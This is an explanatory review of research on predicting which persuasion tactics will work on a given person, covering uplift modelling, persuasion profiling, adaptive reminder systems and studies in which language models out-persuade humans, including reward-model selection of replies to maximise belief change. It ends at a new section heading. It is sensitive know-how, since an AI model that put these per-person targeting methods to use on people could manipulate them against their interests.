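# Predicting which conversational tactics will persuade a particular person

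## What is being predicted when a system judges that a tactic will work on someone?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes, favours or does by communicating with them. Salespeople, doctors, charity canvassers and political campaigners have always adapted their attempts to the person, mostly by intuition. Software can do this using data. For example, a chatbot or reminder service can store several versions of a request, estimate how a given person would respond to each, and use the one with the best estimate. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied such estimates under names including tailoring, personalisation, microtargeting and persuasion profiling. The persuader is the human or machine making the attempt, and the persuadee is the person it is directed at.

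The prediction "this appeal will work on her" is ambiguous. It may mean that she will agree after hearing the appeal, that she will agree because of it, or only that people like her tend to. A system can predict very accurately whether she will agree and still give no guidance on which appeal to use.

### Tactics, outcomes and effects

A tactic is a recognisable way of trying to persuade, such as citing an authority or telling a story (many papers say "strategy"). It is separable from the thing the persuader wants. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, give the example of a digital exercise coach. The coach has one end, more exercise, and several means: it can have the user set a target, show her what her friends are doing, or pass on advice from a fitness instructor. For their list of means they went to the psychologist Robert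 Cialdini, who describes six principles:

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour, even one they never asked for.
- Scarcity: people value a thing more when there is little of it.
- Authority: people more readily obey and believe a legitimate authority.
- Commitment and consistency: people try to act in line with what they have already said or done.
- Consensus, or social proof: people do what they see others doing.
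- Liking: people say yes to those they like.

Cialdini's six principles are a coarse way to divide up persuasion tactics. Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, review taxonomies with 16, 42, 53 and 64 entries before choosing Cialdini's. A broad label like "authority" covers both a doctor's advice and a professor's endorsement. The less these messages resemble each other, the less reliable an estimate for the whole label is. A finer list fixes this problem but leaves fewer past cases per entry to base an estimate on.

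Studies of conversation use lists of tactics closer to what people actually type. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online conversations in which one participant tried to persuade another to donate part of their task earnings to Save the Children. They found ten tactics, including logical appeals, emotional appeals, personal stories, and making a small request before a larger one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instead assigned language models one of eight tactics at random for each conversation. These included presenting many facts and pieces of evidence, storytelling, and moral reframing, which means arguing from values the other person already holds.

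The outcome is whatever the researcher records. In those political experiments, it was agreement with a statement on a 0 to 100 scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of scale and, in a further study, real-money donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured signatures on real petitions, counting only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

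A prediction that a tactic will work on someone needs to specify the outcome, because a tactic's effect on attitudes is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the petition study, the effect on people's support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). Fifteen points is not many for a correlation, but a second experiment, which compared eight tactics, had a similar result. Facts about the issue were among the best tactics for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. They raised signing by 16.2 percentage points (pp) over the control group, compared with 23.7 pp for a prompt that let the model mix all the tactics. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. *Matching the Intervention to Its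 Intended Outcome* (2025), a chapter in *The Handbook of Personalized Persuasion*, reaches a similar view from theory. It proposes that information bears most directly on beliefs, emotional experience on attitudes, and practice on behaviour, so the best tactic for the same person can depend on which of these the persuader wants to change.

The persuasive effect of a tactic is the difference between a person's outcome under it and the outcome the same person would have had under a stated alternative. The alternative is part of the number. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation heavy on facts moved agreement by 10.6 pp compared with no persuasive conversation at all. Compared with a model whose whole instruction was to be as persuasive as it could, the gain was about 2.3 pp. Someone deciding whether to deploy a persuader wants the larger figure, and someone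 choosing between tactics wants the smaller. (A percentage point here is one step on the 0 to 100 scale. When the outcome is a signature, it is one person in a hundred.)

### Predicting a yes and predicting a change

Suppose a charity can ask for a donation using either an expert's endorsement or a story about one child. Anna agrees 80% of the time, whichever she hears. Ben agrees 10% of the time after the endorsement and 30% of the time after the story. A model that predicts who will donate correctly ranks Anna far above Ben, but the choice of tactic matters only for Ben, who is three times as likely to donate after the story as after the endorsement.

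Marketers do this with uplift modelling, a branch of statistics that classifies customers by what they would do with and without an approach from the company. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes four groups: "sure things" buy regardless, "lost causes" never buy, "persuadables" buy only if the company approaches them, and "do-not-disturbs" buy only if it leaves them alone.

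*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) shows that a forecast of what people will do can be a poor guide to whom a message will influence. In 2017, a field experiment at the City University of New York sent reminders to a random half of some 25,000 community college students who had not yet renewed their financial aid applications. The reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues estimate that if the university could remind only some students, the intuitive rule of choosing those least likely to file, which requires only a forecast of filing, would have done very badly. The students to put first were those with middling chances of filing, and by reminding half the students, the preferred policy would have kept around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. The forecast was still useful as an input, because direct estimates of the reminders'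 effect were noisy and the models that did best included it.

### The outcome nobody sees

Some notation makes the distinction exact. Write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have under tactic a, and Y(b) for the outcome the same person would have under tactic b. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The person's own effect is Y(a) − Y(b). Let x stand for everything the system has on record about the person. The conditional average effect is

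E[Y(a) − Y(b) | x],

the average effect among all the people who share x. A policy is a rule that maps x to a tactic, and the obvious policy picks the tactic with the higher predicted outcome, E[Y(a) | x] or E[Y(b) | x]. If a is the endorsement and b the story, Ben's figure is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, so he gets the story. Anna's is zero, and the policy may as well toss a coin. The policy does compare predicted outcomes, which may look like the mistake with the financial-aid reminders, but it compares one person under two tactics, where the bad rule compared different people under one.

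The difficulty is that nobody ever observes both Y(a) and Y(b). Once Ben has heard the story, what he would have done after the endorsement on that occasion is gone for good. Randomisation gets round this for averages. If a coin decides who hears what, then people with the same x who heard a and who heard b differ only by chance, and the gap between their average outcomes estimates the conditional average effect. (In the Save the Children conversations the persuaders chose their own tactics as they went. A link between emotional appeals and small donations could mean that the appeals failed, or that persuaders resorted to them with reluctant partners.)

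Randomised experiments do not reveal how a change affects each individual. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where half of the users shown version A click, as do half of those shown version B. The data would be the same whether the change affected nobody or won over everyone who would have ignored A and put off everyone who would have clicked on it.

A less extreme case shows how much room is left. Suppose 20% of people comply without a tactic and 30% comply with it. Both columns below fit those figures, for every 100 people:

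| | If the tactic puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Comply either way | 20 | 0 |
| Comply only with the tactic | 10 | 30 |
| Comply only without it | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse either way | 70 | 50 |

So the share who comply because of the tactic could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Tian and Pearl (2013) give the general formula in *Probabilities of Causation*. If p is the compliance rate with the tactic and q the rate without it, the share is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. They prove that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions, so a larger experiment of the same kind would not narrow the range.

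The usual further assumption is that the tactic never puts anyone off, in which case the share is exactly 10%. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, make that assumption and divide by the number of people who would otherwise have refused. They call the result the persuasion rate, which here is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The assumption may not hold for a given tactic. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminding people of an earlier commitment raised compliance among those with a strong preference for consistency and lowered it among those with a weak one.

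Knowing more about people can narrow the range, as Kallus shows for the general case. Suppose 20 of the 100 are regular donors, of whom 18 comply when the tactic is used and 18 when it is not. Of the other 80, 12 comply when it is used and 2 when it is not. The totals are still 30 and 20. But the tactic can account for the compliance of at most 2 regular donors, since only 2 would refuse without it, and for that of between 10 and 12 of the other 80. The range for all 100 people therefore shrinks from 10–30 to 10–14.

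### What "for you" can mean

A system that predicts a tactic's effect on someone is usually predicting the average effect on people who share that person's measured traits. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) shows how much this conditional average effect can differ from the effect on an individual. In its example, a person's effect depends on one trait the researcher measures and another the researcher does not, and the two can offset each other so that the conditional average effect is the same positive number for everybody. Individual effects still vary widely around it. With the paper's numbers, about 36% of people would have a negative effect, and even a perfect estimate of the conditional average would not help identify them.

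The same goes for Anna. If "80% under either tactic" describes a thousand people who match Anna on x, as many as 200 of them might donate only after the story and another 200 only after the endorsement. The choice of tactic would determine whether those 400 people donate, but the system has nothing in x to tell them apart.

The alternative is to observe one person many times. Kaptein and van Halteren imagine a screen beside a building's entrance that encourages people to use the revolving door to keep the heat in. A camera recognises each visitor, the screen shows one of several messages, and the system counts how often each message succeeds with that visitor. The resulting prediction is more literally about you, but it is still an average, taken over repeated observations of you instead of over people like you. The occasions must also be comparable, as Vegetabile points out for individual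 effects in general. Door choices and weekly reminders roughly meet this condition, but a petition doesn't, because someone who has already signed it can no longer be persuaded to sign.

### Where the information comes from

A system can draw x from three sources: the person's measured or inferred traits, their past responses, and the conversation itself.

Traits have the longest history. Most of the early work drew on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. On the model's central route, people weigh the arguments. On its peripheral route, they rely on cues that are easier to process, such as how many others have bought the product. The route a person takes depends on their "motivation and ability", in the words of Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.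 This gave researchers a reason to expect that one message would not suit everyone. People who enjoy hard thinking should care more about the quality of an argument, and anyone should think more about a message that feels personally relevant. Health communicators based tailoring on the second idea, choosing messages to fit each individual's characteristics. Wang and colleagues still gave the model as their rationale in 2019, and scored each participant on 23 psychological characteristics. The evidence for the model is less consistent than its influence suggests. Kaptein and van Halteren point to a meta-analysis of experiments on argument strength that found mixed results. Even if the model is right, it does not predict how much more likely Ben is to donate after a story.

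Persuasion profiling, which dates from around 2010, stores estimates of how well each tactic works on one identified person. Mayer and colleagues quote a 2010 definition of persuasion profiles as "collections of expected effects of different influence strategies for a specific individual". *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, by Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, describes how to build a profile from either questionnaire scores or observed behaviour. To use behaviour, a system must be able to recognise the person, make the same request by different means, and measure whether the request succeeded. It then revises the estimates after each response, and it needs no theory of why authority fails with this person and consensus succeeds. It does need an entry for every tactic, because if stories and endorsements both succeed with Anna 80% of the time, her profile gives no reason to choose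 stories over endorsements. The same tactics can also serve different ends, so a profile that a company builds from exercise reminders could later help to sell the same person a loan. This is part of why profiling raises the question of where persuasion turns into manipulation.

The conversation is the newest source, and language models made it practical to use. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations. The model, a version of GPT-4o, predicts from the dialogue so far how much the persuadee's belief will change. At each turn the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This policy has the same form as before, with the transcript as x and individual replies in place of tactics. The persuadee's side of the transcript is identical for every draft, so someone who is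 easy to persuade may raise all the scores without determining which reply scores highest. Choosing the best reply depends on whether the reward model predicts the differences between replies correctly.

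## Do people differ enough in what persuades them for prediction to pay?

The choice between an endorsement and a story mattered for Ben but not for Anna. A system that predicts which tactic suits whom is useful only if many people are like Ben, if they don't all respond best to the same tactic, and if the system can find out who responds to what. Otherwise a persuader may as well pick the tactic with the highest average effect and use it on everyone. Researchers have found large differences in what persuades people when testing the same people repeatedly, but mostly small differences when comparing groups of voters or survey participants.

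### Testing the same person repeatedly

The evidence for large differences comes mainly from *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012), which reports two experiments on how people rate books. In the first, 179 students rated 14 science fiction novels online. Each book's description appeared below the reason the researchers had supposedly picked it. Some reasons appealed to consensus ("Over a million copies sold!"), some to authority and some to scarcity, and others were neutral control messages. For each of these, a student saw two books and answered four questions about each on a ten-point scale, such as how likely they would be to buy it. The difference between a student's ratings of the consensus books and the control books estimates the effect of consensus on that student.

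Two books per tactic is very little to judge a person by, so Kaptein and Eckles used a multilevel model, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average for everyone, and pulls it further when the data are noisier. They compared three versions. In the simplest, a tactic has the same effect on everybody. In the second, some people are more persuadable than others, but someone who responds well to one tactic responds equally well to the rest. In the most flexible, every person has a separate effect for every tactic, and this version fitted the data best. If people had differed only in general persuadability, a system would have had no reason to choose different tactics for different people.

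Consensus and authority both raised ratings on average, by similar amounts, and scarcity had no clear effect. The estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41.3% of the students, but this doesn't establish that the tactic backfires on two people in five. The high share of negative estimates partly reflects how weak the tactic is on average. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, half would be negative for a tactic with no average effect, and 41.3% would be negative when their standard deviation is about 4.5 times their mean.

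Kaptein and Eckles also think the figure is too high, because their estimate of how much people differ includes passing moods and other noise. Their more cautious count includes only the 23 of the 179 students (12.8%) whose estimates were significantly below zero. If consensus had no effect on anyone, an ordinary test at the 5% level would still pick out four or five by chance. So some students probably did rate books lower because of the message.

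A student who happened to dislike both consensus books would also look like a student whom consensus puts off. The second experiment dealt with much of this problem. Seventy community college students visited a mock online bookstore in three sessions, about a week apart, and rated six books under each tactic, with the books randomly assigned to tactics. The differences between people persisted across the sessions and were not much smaller than in the first experiment, so moods cannot explain most of them. The results show that some people consistently rate books higher with one tactic and others with another, which is what a system needs to choose between tactics. But because this experiment had no control messages, it does not show that any tactic does worse than no tactic. The only evidence for that comes from the single session of the first experiment.

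Kaptein and van Halteren nevertheless repeat the claim about backfiring, writing that appeals to authority work on average but can be counter-effective "for up to 35% of the population". They cite Kaptein and Eckles, who calculated such a share for appeals to consensus, not authority. If the 35% comes from the same kind of estimate, it is an upper limit on the share of students who reacted badly to a line of text above a novel, and a poor guide to how many patients would react badly to a doctor's advice.

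Both experiments also tested whether personality scores could replace this repeated measurement. The students answered 18 questions on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and ten on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). These scores improved the model's fit but explained only a small part of the variation between people. Adding a separate effect for each person improved the fit again, so the questionnaires did not capture everything that a student's earlier ratings showed about their responses to tactics.

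### Traits and tactics in conversation

A line above a book description is very different from a conversation. Wang and colleagues looked for links between traits and tactics in their 1,017 Save the Children conversations. Before they were paired, participants answered 62 questions about their personality, moral concerns, values and decision-making style. Research assistants then labelled the persuader's tactics sentence by sentence in 300 of the conversations. Seven of the ten tactics were appeals, including citing the charity's credentials, promising to donate as well, and explaining how to donate. The other three were questions about the charity, the task or the persuadee's own life ("Do you have kids?").

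After removing repeat participants, Wang and colleagues had 252 persuadees to analyse. They used the tactics, the person's traits, and interactions between the two to predict whether each person donated. An interaction tests whether a tactic goes with more giving among people who score high on a trait than among people who score low.

Explaining how to donate was the only tactic significantly linked to donating across all persuadees, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who already meant to give may have asked how. Emotional appeals had no significant overall link, but they were linked to more donations among extroverts. Questions about the persuadee's own life were linked to more donations among neurotic people and fewer among people who highly value authority.

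There are good reasons not to use these results as rules for choosing tactics. Wang and colleagues report 130 combinations of a trait and a tactic. At the usual 5% threshold, six or seven of these should come out significant even if traits made no difference, and at least eleven did. That is more than chance would usually produce, but not by much, and they mention no correction for the number of tests. Some of the eleven may be real, but we can't tell which from the data. In their conclusion, they even suggest asking open-minded people about the charity, based on a combination that was not significant. Since the persuaders chose their own tactics, even a reliable interaction might have another cause.

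Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and "caution against overinterpreting these interaction effects". They planned to check the effects once they had labelled the rest of the conversations. The collection is weak evidence that personality determines which tactic works, though other researchers later used it to train persuasive dialogue systems.

### Groups that respond alike

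Political scientists have run far larger experiments on differences between groups. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Most persuasion research finds small average effects, and they wanted to know whether these averages hide large effects in particular circumstances, such as when an advertisement is shown to one party's supporters or attacks an opponent.

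It mostly did not. According to *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, the advertisements moved people's ratings of the candidates by 0.056 scale points on average. The effect was 0.035 points larger on Democrats than on Republicans, with a standard error of 0.035, so the difference could easily be chance. The average effect on which candidate people intended to vote for was smaller still, at 0.7 percentage points, and was not distinguishable from zero.

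Effects described as "similar across groups" could still differ. With a standard error of 0.035, the gap between the parties could be about 0.10 points, nearly twice the average effect. Coppock and colleagues also ran four tests of whether their estimates varied more than sampling error would explain, and found that they did in one, on candidate ratings by subgroup. So there may be differences that are large relative to the average effect, but they are small in absolute terms, which is what a campaign would care about.

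In a 2026 comparison of language models with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They were randomly matched with an AI or a human persuader and weren't told which. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than every group, by margins ranging from 4.6 percentage points over the debaters to 8.2 over the ordinary participants.

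Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI's advantage depended on any of 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics of the person being persuaded, this time correcting for multiple tests. Two made a significant difference. The AI's lead was 8.7 pp among people who started out fairly opposed to the position (25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 pp among those who started out fairly favourable (75th percentile), perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp). When the researchers split the sample into 49 subgroups, the lead was significant in 45.

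This result compares AI persuaders with human ones, though, rather than comparing tactics. Every AI persuader in these policy conversations had instructions to use the same tactic, providing a lot of information. Although 12 of 14 variables made no clear difference to the AI's lead over humans, some of those people might still have responded better to a story.

When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages as short and slow as those of coached debaters, its advantage over them disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They offer several possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a given person finds most convincing. If this is right, people do differ in what persuades them, but the AI can make many arguments instead of predicting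 which one will work. Their data do not separate this explanation from the others, such as people taking the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

### How both can be right

Kaptein and Eckles estimated how much individuals differ, while the political researchers estimated how much the averages of groups differ. Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, as they might among the thousand people who match Anna. Democrats and Republicans could therefore respond identically on average even if individuals in both parties differ widely. To detect that variation, a researcher would have to find a trait that predicts who responds well or test the same people repeatedly.

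Kaptein and Eckles found that personality scores did little to separate people who responded well to a tactic from those who responded badly, but repeated measurement did much more. Findings in the two literatures therefore roughly agree on the value of standard traits. Knowing only a voter's party and age, or a shopper's score on a short personality test, is unlikely to help much in predicting which tactic will work.

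The studies also made different comparisons. Coppock and colleagues compared an advertisement with a placebo, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with a person. Only Kaptein and Eckles compared several tactics on the same individual. Their setting probably helped them find large differences, because few people have a firm opinion about a science fiction novel they have just seen for the first time, and one line of text might easily raise or lower their rating. By late 2016, most Americans had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. To find out whether the variation among book buyers also exists among voters, an experiment would have to expose the same voters to several tactics, several times each.

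### When a difference is worth acting on

Large, stable differences between people may still be useless for choosing a tactic. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, explain why with an example in which a shop sends each customer one of two text messages. Message A might be that a sale is about to end, and message B that stock is running low. How much a customer spends depends on the message and on the customer's income, x, which has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the paper's scale.

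In their first version of the example, spending is

A = 22 + 0.5x and B = 34 − 1.5x.

Average spending is 24.5 after A and 26.5 after B, so B is the best single message. But spending at income x is 22 + 0.5x after A and 34 − 1.5x after B, so A does better with customers whose incomes are above 6, about a quarter of the total. Sending them A instead of B earns roughly 1.8 more from each, or a little over 0.4 averaged over all customers. Shchetkina and Berman give average spending under this tailored policy as 26.9, a gain of 0.4 over sending B to everyone.

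In the second version,

A = 17 + 0.5x and B = 39 − 1.5x.

Message B now averages 31.5 and message A averages 19.5. The lines cross at x = 11, four standard deviations above the mean. Only about three customers in every 100,000 lie above that point, so tailoring gains almost nothing. Yet the slopes are the same as before, so the difference between the two messages varies from customer to customer as much as it did in the first version. A researcher who tested only for heterogeneity, meaning variation in the effect between people, would find the same amount in both versions.

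People may differ in which message persuades them most, or only in how much the same message persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues' result on prior attitudes resembles the second case. The AI was more persuasive than humans both among people who started out opposed and among those who started out favourable, though its lead was more than twice as large among the opposed. Someone choosing between the AI and a human persuader would therefore choose the AI for either group.

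Shchetkina and Berman turn this into a general formula for the gain from tailoring. They assume that each person has an outcome under A and an outcome under B, that both vary across people along a bell curve, and that the policy knows everyone's outcomes perfectly. The gain then depends on three things:

- σ, the variation within a tactic: how much outcomes differ between people who all receive the same tactic.
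- ρ, the correlation across tactics: whether the people with high outcomes under one tactic also have high outcomes under the other.
- d, the gap between the two tactics' averages.

The first two combine into the spread of people's own differences between A and B, which has a standard deviation of τ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The gain over the best single tactic is

τ·φ(d/τ) − d·[1 − Φ(d/τ)],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of that point. The formula is less forbidding with some numbers in it:

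| Gap between averages (d) | Share of people for whom the weaker tactic is better | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40τ |
| 0.5τ | 31% | 0.20τ |
| 1τ | 16% | 0.08τ |
| 2τ | 2% | 0.008τ |

As the two tactics' average effects move further apart, the gain from prediction shrinks much faster than the share of people who would be better off with the weaker tactic. When the averages are one τ apart, that share is still about one in six, but most of those people would gain only a little from switching.

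Shchetkina and Berman think earlier work on personalisation overlooked the correlation. Suppose a population contains only people like Anna, who gives whichever tactic she hears, and people who never give. Responses to each tactic vary enormously, but the same people give under both, so ρ is close to 1, τ is close to zero and there is nothing to gain from tailoring. Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 more than doubles τ. Kaptein and Eckles's results are encouraging for tailoring by this standard. Consensus and authority had similar average effects, but their effects on the same person were only moderately correlated, and some students responded well to consensus and badly to authority.

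Adding tactics can reduce the gain from tailoring over using the best single tactic for everyone. More tactics never make the best possible tailored policy worse, but they may include one that beats nearly all the others for nearly everyone, which leaves less to gain from tailoring. In Shchetkina and Berman's simulations, this happened when most tactics had the same average outcome and a few stood out. The gain from tailoring first rose and then fell as the number of tactics grew, even though the simulated policy used every person's exact outcomes.

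### Two trials of flu-vaccination messages

Shchetkina and Berman tested their model on two large field experiments in which researchers texted people to encourage them to get a flu shot. One covered Walmart customers, and the other covered patients with upcoming appointments at two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. In both experiments, the researchers assigned messages at random and sent none to one group. The average message raised the vaccination rate by 2.0 percentage points at Walmart and 1.8 percentage points at Penn and Geisinger.

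To estimate what tailoring would have added, Shchetkina and Berman trained five methods of matching messages to people on 70% of each dataset and tested the resulting policies on the other 30%. They didn't need to send new messages, because the original ones were assigned at random and some people in that 30% had already received the message the policy would have chosen for them. Those people's vaccination rate, weighted by how likely each message was to be assigned, estimates what the policy would achieve.

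| | Walmart | Penn and Geisinger |
|---|---|---|
| People | 689,693 | 74,811 |
| Different messages | 22 | 19 |
| Characteristics recorded per person | 12 | 22 |
| Vaccinated under best single message | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Vaccinated under best tailored policy | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Relative gain | 4% | 18% |

Both gains come from the best of the five methods, a "causal forest", which searches for groups of people who differ in their response to a message. The other four gained between 0% and 3% at Walmart and between 3% and 11% at Penn and Geisinger. Reporting the best of five slightly overstates the benefit of tailoring, since some of that method's lead may be luck. The Walmart gain is 1.2 pp, and each of the two rates being compared has a standard error of 0.5 or 0.6 pp, so the true gain could be close to zero. The 5.8 pp gain at Penn and Geisinger is more convincing but surprisingly large.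 It is about three times the average message's gain over no message, and the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.8 pp. A new trial that actually sent people their tailored messages would tell us more than another analysis of the old one.

The difference between the trials fits the model, which predicted gains of 1% at Walmart and 18% at Penn and Geisinger. Average responses to the messages varied by the same small amount in both. The correlation across messages was less favourable at Penn and Geisinger (0.80, against 0.61 at Walmart), but the variation within a message that the recorded characteristics could predict was more than three times as large (σ = 0.267, against 0.078). The formula for τ therefore gives about 0.17 for Penn and Geisinger and 0.07 for Walmart. When Shchetkina and Berman gave the Walmart trial the other trial's σ and changed nothing else, its predicted gain rose from 0.4 pp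 to 10 pp.

Most of that variation came from knowing more about people. The health systems' records included previous flu vaccination, smoking, height and weight, none of which the Walmart data had. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the characteristics in both datasets, σ at Penn and Geisinger dropped from 0.267 to 0.089, close to Walmart's figure. With the fuller records, the policy for Penn and Geisinger could, for instance, send "Share a joke about the flu" to very young people with no previous vaccination, a group that the Walmart records could not identify.

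Tailoring based on poor information can work less well than sending everyone the same message, because noisy estimates lead to some people getting the wrong message. Shchetkina and Berman cite one experiment on free product trials in which offering everyone the shortest trial beat policies that tailored the length. In another, tailored policies performed between 31% worse and 15% better than the best uniform policy, depending on the data they used.

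Besides collecting better data, a persuader can change the tactics. In both flu trials, the model predicts that a 1% reduction in the correlation across messages would raise the gain more than a 1% improvement in any other factor would. Reducing the correlation means testing tactics that work for different reasons, such as a joke and a doctor's recommendation, instead of several versions of the same reminder. But such tactics may also differ more in how well they work on average, and a wider gap between the averages reduces the gain.

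## How does a system learn from how a person responded before?

A person's earlier responses are a better guide than personality scores to which tactics work on them, but a system has no responses from a new person and collects them one attempt at a time. It has to keep choosing tactics while its estimates of how well each one works are still rough, because they are based on very few attempts. Kaptein and van Halteren built a system that does this and tested it for six months on 1,129 customers of a commercial exercise service.

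### One request, several tactics

The customers carried a small activity monitor in a pocket or on a necklace. To get feedback and coaching, they had to connect it to a computer and upload their data. The service emailed anyone who had not uploaded for three days, and again after six days. Kaptein and van Halteren's system chose one paragraph of that email.

To build a profile from behaviour, a system must recognise the person, make the same request in different ways and measure whether each one succeeds. In this study, every customer had a scrambled ID, which stayed the same from one email to the next without revealing who they were. The researchers wrote two paragraphs each for authority ("Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data"), consensus and scarcity, and kept the plain reminder as a fourth option. A small image in each email let the server log when the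 customer opened it, and a reminder counted as a success if the customer uploaded data within the next 24 hours. The system updated the profiles once a day with the latest results.

### From a short record to an estimate

Suppose authority has worked on a customer 3 times in 10. The obvious estimate of its success rate with her is 30%. Kaptein and van Halteren instead combine her record with what is known about other people:

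estimate = (k + M·m) / (n + M),

where k is the number of successes in n attempts with this person, m is the average success rate in the population, and M is the weight given to that average. The population average counts as much as M attempts with the person herself. If authority works 70% of the time overall and M is 10, her estimate is (3 + 7) / (10 + 10), or 50%. As her own record grows, the population average matters less:

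| Successes with this person | Her record alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts yet | – | 70% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 64% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 34% |

Pulling her estimate towards the average makes sense even in a personal profile, because short records depend heavily on luck. Someone who responds to appeals to authority half the time will respond to three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time. When most people respond well to a tactic, someone with a poor record is often an ordinary responder whose results were low by chance.

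With m = 70%, a weight of 10 is right if people's true success rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. In that case, an estimate from ten attempts alone is typically off by 14 points, and so is the population average. The combined estimate is typically off by just under 10. These errors are averages over many people, though. For a customer who truly responds to authority only 30% of the time, the combined estimate of 50% is worse than her own record.

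The more alike people are, the larger M should be. Kaptein and van Halteren had no data on how much people differ before their trial, so they chose highly uncertain starting values of 52% for authority, 50% for consensus, 47% for scarcity and 39% for the plain reminder. Their variance corresponds to an M of only about 1.5. A single failure would therefore cut the estimate for authority from 52% to 31%, and after a few emails the profile would mostly reflect the customer's own record, including the effects of luck.

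### Choosing while still learning

A bandit algorithm sometimes tries tactics that don't currently have the highest estimate. A system that always sent the tactic with the highest estimate might never try consensus again if it happened to fail the first two times, so it would never correct an estimate that was too low.

Kaptein and van Halteren used a bandit rule called randomised probability matching, or Thompson sampling. For each tactic, the system keeps a distribution showing how plausible each possible success rate is, given the evidence so far. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. Before each email, the system draws one success rate at random from each tactic's distribution and uses the tactic with the highest draw.

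Suppose the system estimates that authority works 50% of the time, based on the equivalent of 20 attempts, and that consensus works 45% of the time, based on only four. Consensus will have the higher draw about two times in five, because its true rate could easily be well above 50%. If both estimates were based on a thousand attempts, consensus would have the higher draw only about one time in 80. The system sends each tactic about as often as the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far, so it experiments a great deal at first and gradually less, but never stops entirely.

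### What the reminder trial found

Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned customers to four groups. The first group received the plain reminder every time. The second always received an authority paragraph, because 80 people in a pretest had rated authority the most motivating. The third received the different kinds of message at random, and the fourth received whatever the adaptive system chose. A customer counted as a dropout if they uploaded nothing in the last 30 days of the trial.

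| Group | Successful reminders | Dropouts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Always authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate, though the differences between groups could easily be chance (p = 0.50). The authority group, meant to represent the best single tactic, came last. Apparently, either the pretest ratings predicted customers' behavior poorly or the paragraphs made little difference to anyone. The type of message had no significant effect on average (p = 0.19), and Kaptein and van Halteren describe the messages as not very convincing.

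Their case for adapting is that success fell most slowly in the adaptive group as customers received more reminders. Over ten reminders, the odds of success fell by about a third more with the plain reminder than with the adaptive system (p = 0.017), and by slightly more than that with the authority reminder (p = 0.006). Perhaps the plain reminder was more successful at first and then lost its effect faster, which would explain why it had both the highest average success and a steep decline. The statistical model can't show this because it gives all four groups the same starting success rate.

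The best test of learning is the comparison with the random group, which also received varied emails but without adaptation. The adaptive group's decline was also slower than the random group's, but not significantly (p = 0.13), and the two groups had similar dropout rates. Variety alone might therefore account for much of the adaptive system's advantage.

Tests in online shops have had more favourable results. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) compared a shop that used persuasion profiles with a non-adaptive version and reported higher revenue for the adaptive one. Three later field studies in *Automated adaptive selling* (Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen, 2018) found that adapting sales tactics significantly increased click-through rates. These results favour adapting, but they show a gain over the best single tactic only if the non-adaptive shops used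 that tactic.

### Adding the person's circumstances

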